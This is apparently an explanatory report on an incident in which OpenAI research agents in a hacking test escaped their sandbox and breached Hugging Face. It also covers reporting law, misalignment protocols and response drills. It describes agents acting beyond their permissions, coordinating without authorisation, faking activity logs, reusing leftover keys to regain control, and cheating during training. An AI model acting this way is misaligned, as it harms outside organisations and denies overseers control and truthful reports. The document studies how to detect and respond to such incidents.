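| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
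| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI received another alert, found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, told the company that day and told the public the next |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives, and locked away their weights |

Hugging Face removed the intruders about two days after they entered its main systems. At OpenAI, almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the alert that led to a full response, although the company moved quickly once it had found the link.

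At the time of the decision on 27 June, staff knew that agents in the hacking test were exchanging messages and using the package service to move through the network, but they seem to have had no rule that this behaviour must stop a test. A week later, the leaders who handled the outage didn't know how significant the message board was. OpenAI fixed the known security flaws, and the agents found others within days.

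The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July and the break-in at Hugging Face all happened at weekends. People on call therefore need the authority to act as well as a phone number for someone senior. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI tuned that monitoring after the breach to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would catch something new. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI had already received an alert two weeks before the breach.

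Cleanup was also difficult. On 19 July, a different internal model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. OpenAI also overlooked a little-used version in the research model's family and didn't shut it down until 29 July. A company can avoid this kind of oversight by keeping an up-to-date list of where every version of a model is running.

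Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse after the attack, but the filters on commercial AI models blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish someone studying attack commands from someone using them. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. It now advises other organisations to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident. AI companies could also help by approving trusted investigators in advance.

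### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI limited the period the two groups could examine. Fortune gives it as 7 to 13 July and Mission Local as 26 June to 13 July, but both periods exclude the first sightings in May.

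Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore has a detailed outside account of what the models did, but has to rely mostly on OpenAI for information about its staff's actions.

### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of incident:

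- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

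A state official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody died or was injured, "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law also excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Even without the exclusion, someone would have had to show that the risk of catastrophe was materially higher.

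New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's law, will give companies 72 hours to report an incident, starting in January 2027. The table shows when a report would have been due if such laws had covered the attack. The deadline depends on when OpenAI is considered to have discovered the attack.

| Date of discovery | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when staff traced the alert to the test | 30 June | 12 July |
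| 5 July, when they found agents with administrator control | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, when they found the link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July. A 72-hour deadline counted from either of the earlier dates would have required a report before then, but a 15-day deadline would not have. Even a prompt report might not have helped Hugging Face, because companies report to the state, not to the public. McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm, notes that the state will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027. A report therefore protects other companies only if officials can quickly act on it or pass it on.

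OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, argues that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A simple change would be to require a report whenever a model gets into an outside system without permission, even during testing. This would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and probably also an incident in May in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. The May incident became public only when Reuters reported it months later.

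OpenAI may still face penalties under other laws. California's attorney general has sued the company, claiming that its lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

### When the model itself is the problem

If an outsider misuses a model, the company can block that person and keep the model running. If the company finds strong evidence that the model is misaligned, it has the harder task of deciding whether to keep using the model, whether to go on training it, and whether the company's other models have the same fault.

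In August, OpenAI said it was adding a protocol for misalignment to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff will have to escalate if a model tries to get past its boundaries, coordinates with other agents without permission, or gets around another company's security. The protocol will specify which teams respond and who can pause a model, isolate it, notify those affected and approve a restart. During training, the severity of the behaviour will determine whether staff contain the model immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next one.

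Responders follow the 30-minute rule for pausing, and they can already end an experiment when the monitoring system pages them. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. These rules would have settled the question that staff faced on 27 June. But OpenAI's report doesn't specify the boundaries between severity levels, or what evidence would show that a misaligned model was safe to use again.

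In July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, and moved the weights to restricted storage. Staff then reviewed millions of records from earlier training and tests, and found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. So some of the evidence had existed before the attack, but nobody had looked for it in this way.

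OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol available to customers, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. It reports that a model's tendency to attack computer systems during the hacking test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is a reasonable argument for leaving Sol in service, but it also means that safety depends heavily on those instructions and software, which is a concern wherever staff use the model without them.

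In the night-time example, O'Brien and colleagues imagine a stricter response, in which the company shuts the model down entirely, cancels further training and tells other developers what happened. It also presses them not to give internet access to any existing model trained with more than 70% as much computing power as the one it shut down, until someone has designed a suitable test for deception and power-seeking. OpenAI reported on 26 August that some research was slowly resuming under new controls, while its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI's approach is easier for one company to adopt, because the stricter one works only if rivals cooperate.

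Both approaches depend on knowing when the problem is fixed. If a company trains a model until it stops misbehaving in a particular test, the model may have learned only to hide the behaviour when it recognises that test. Under a good plan, the company would keep an unmodified copy of the model for study, and people who didn't make the repair would judge whether the repair worked, using tests that weren't used in the training.

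### Rehearsals

O'Brien and colleagues want companies to train staff on their plans using scenarios that include likely events, catastrophic ones and behaviour that nobody has seen before. AI companies have published very little about such training. OpenAI's proposals for improving its incident response cover triggers, teams and decision rights, but not drills. OpenAI also plans to have AI continually attack the company's research systems, but this will test its defences more than its staff.

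Governments have published a little more about their rehearsals. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry for a tabletop exercise, in which they talked through their response to an imagined security incident involving an AI system. CISA held a second exercise that September and used the lessons in a guide to sharing information, which it published in January 2025. Such exercises can show whether companies and officials know whom to call, but not whether an AI company's night shift would stop one of its own models.

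The Hugging Face incident would make a good drill, because it is now clear what staff should have done. The organisers could send the on-call team a realistic copy of the 27 June alert on a Saturday evening, with the head of security unreachable. They would record:

- how long it takes someone to stop the test;
- whether that person waits for permission they don't need;
- whether the team saves the records before repairing anything;
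- whether it finds every running copy of the model;
- whether it warns the outside company.

The organisers could give the written protocol to a random half of the teams, much as researchers did with checklists for surgical crises. They should also include some false alarms and make sure nobody gets into trouble for stopping a harmless run. Staff who expect blame for a needless stop will hesitate during a real incident. If the alert on 27 June had been harmless, stopping would have done little more than delay OpenAI's test.
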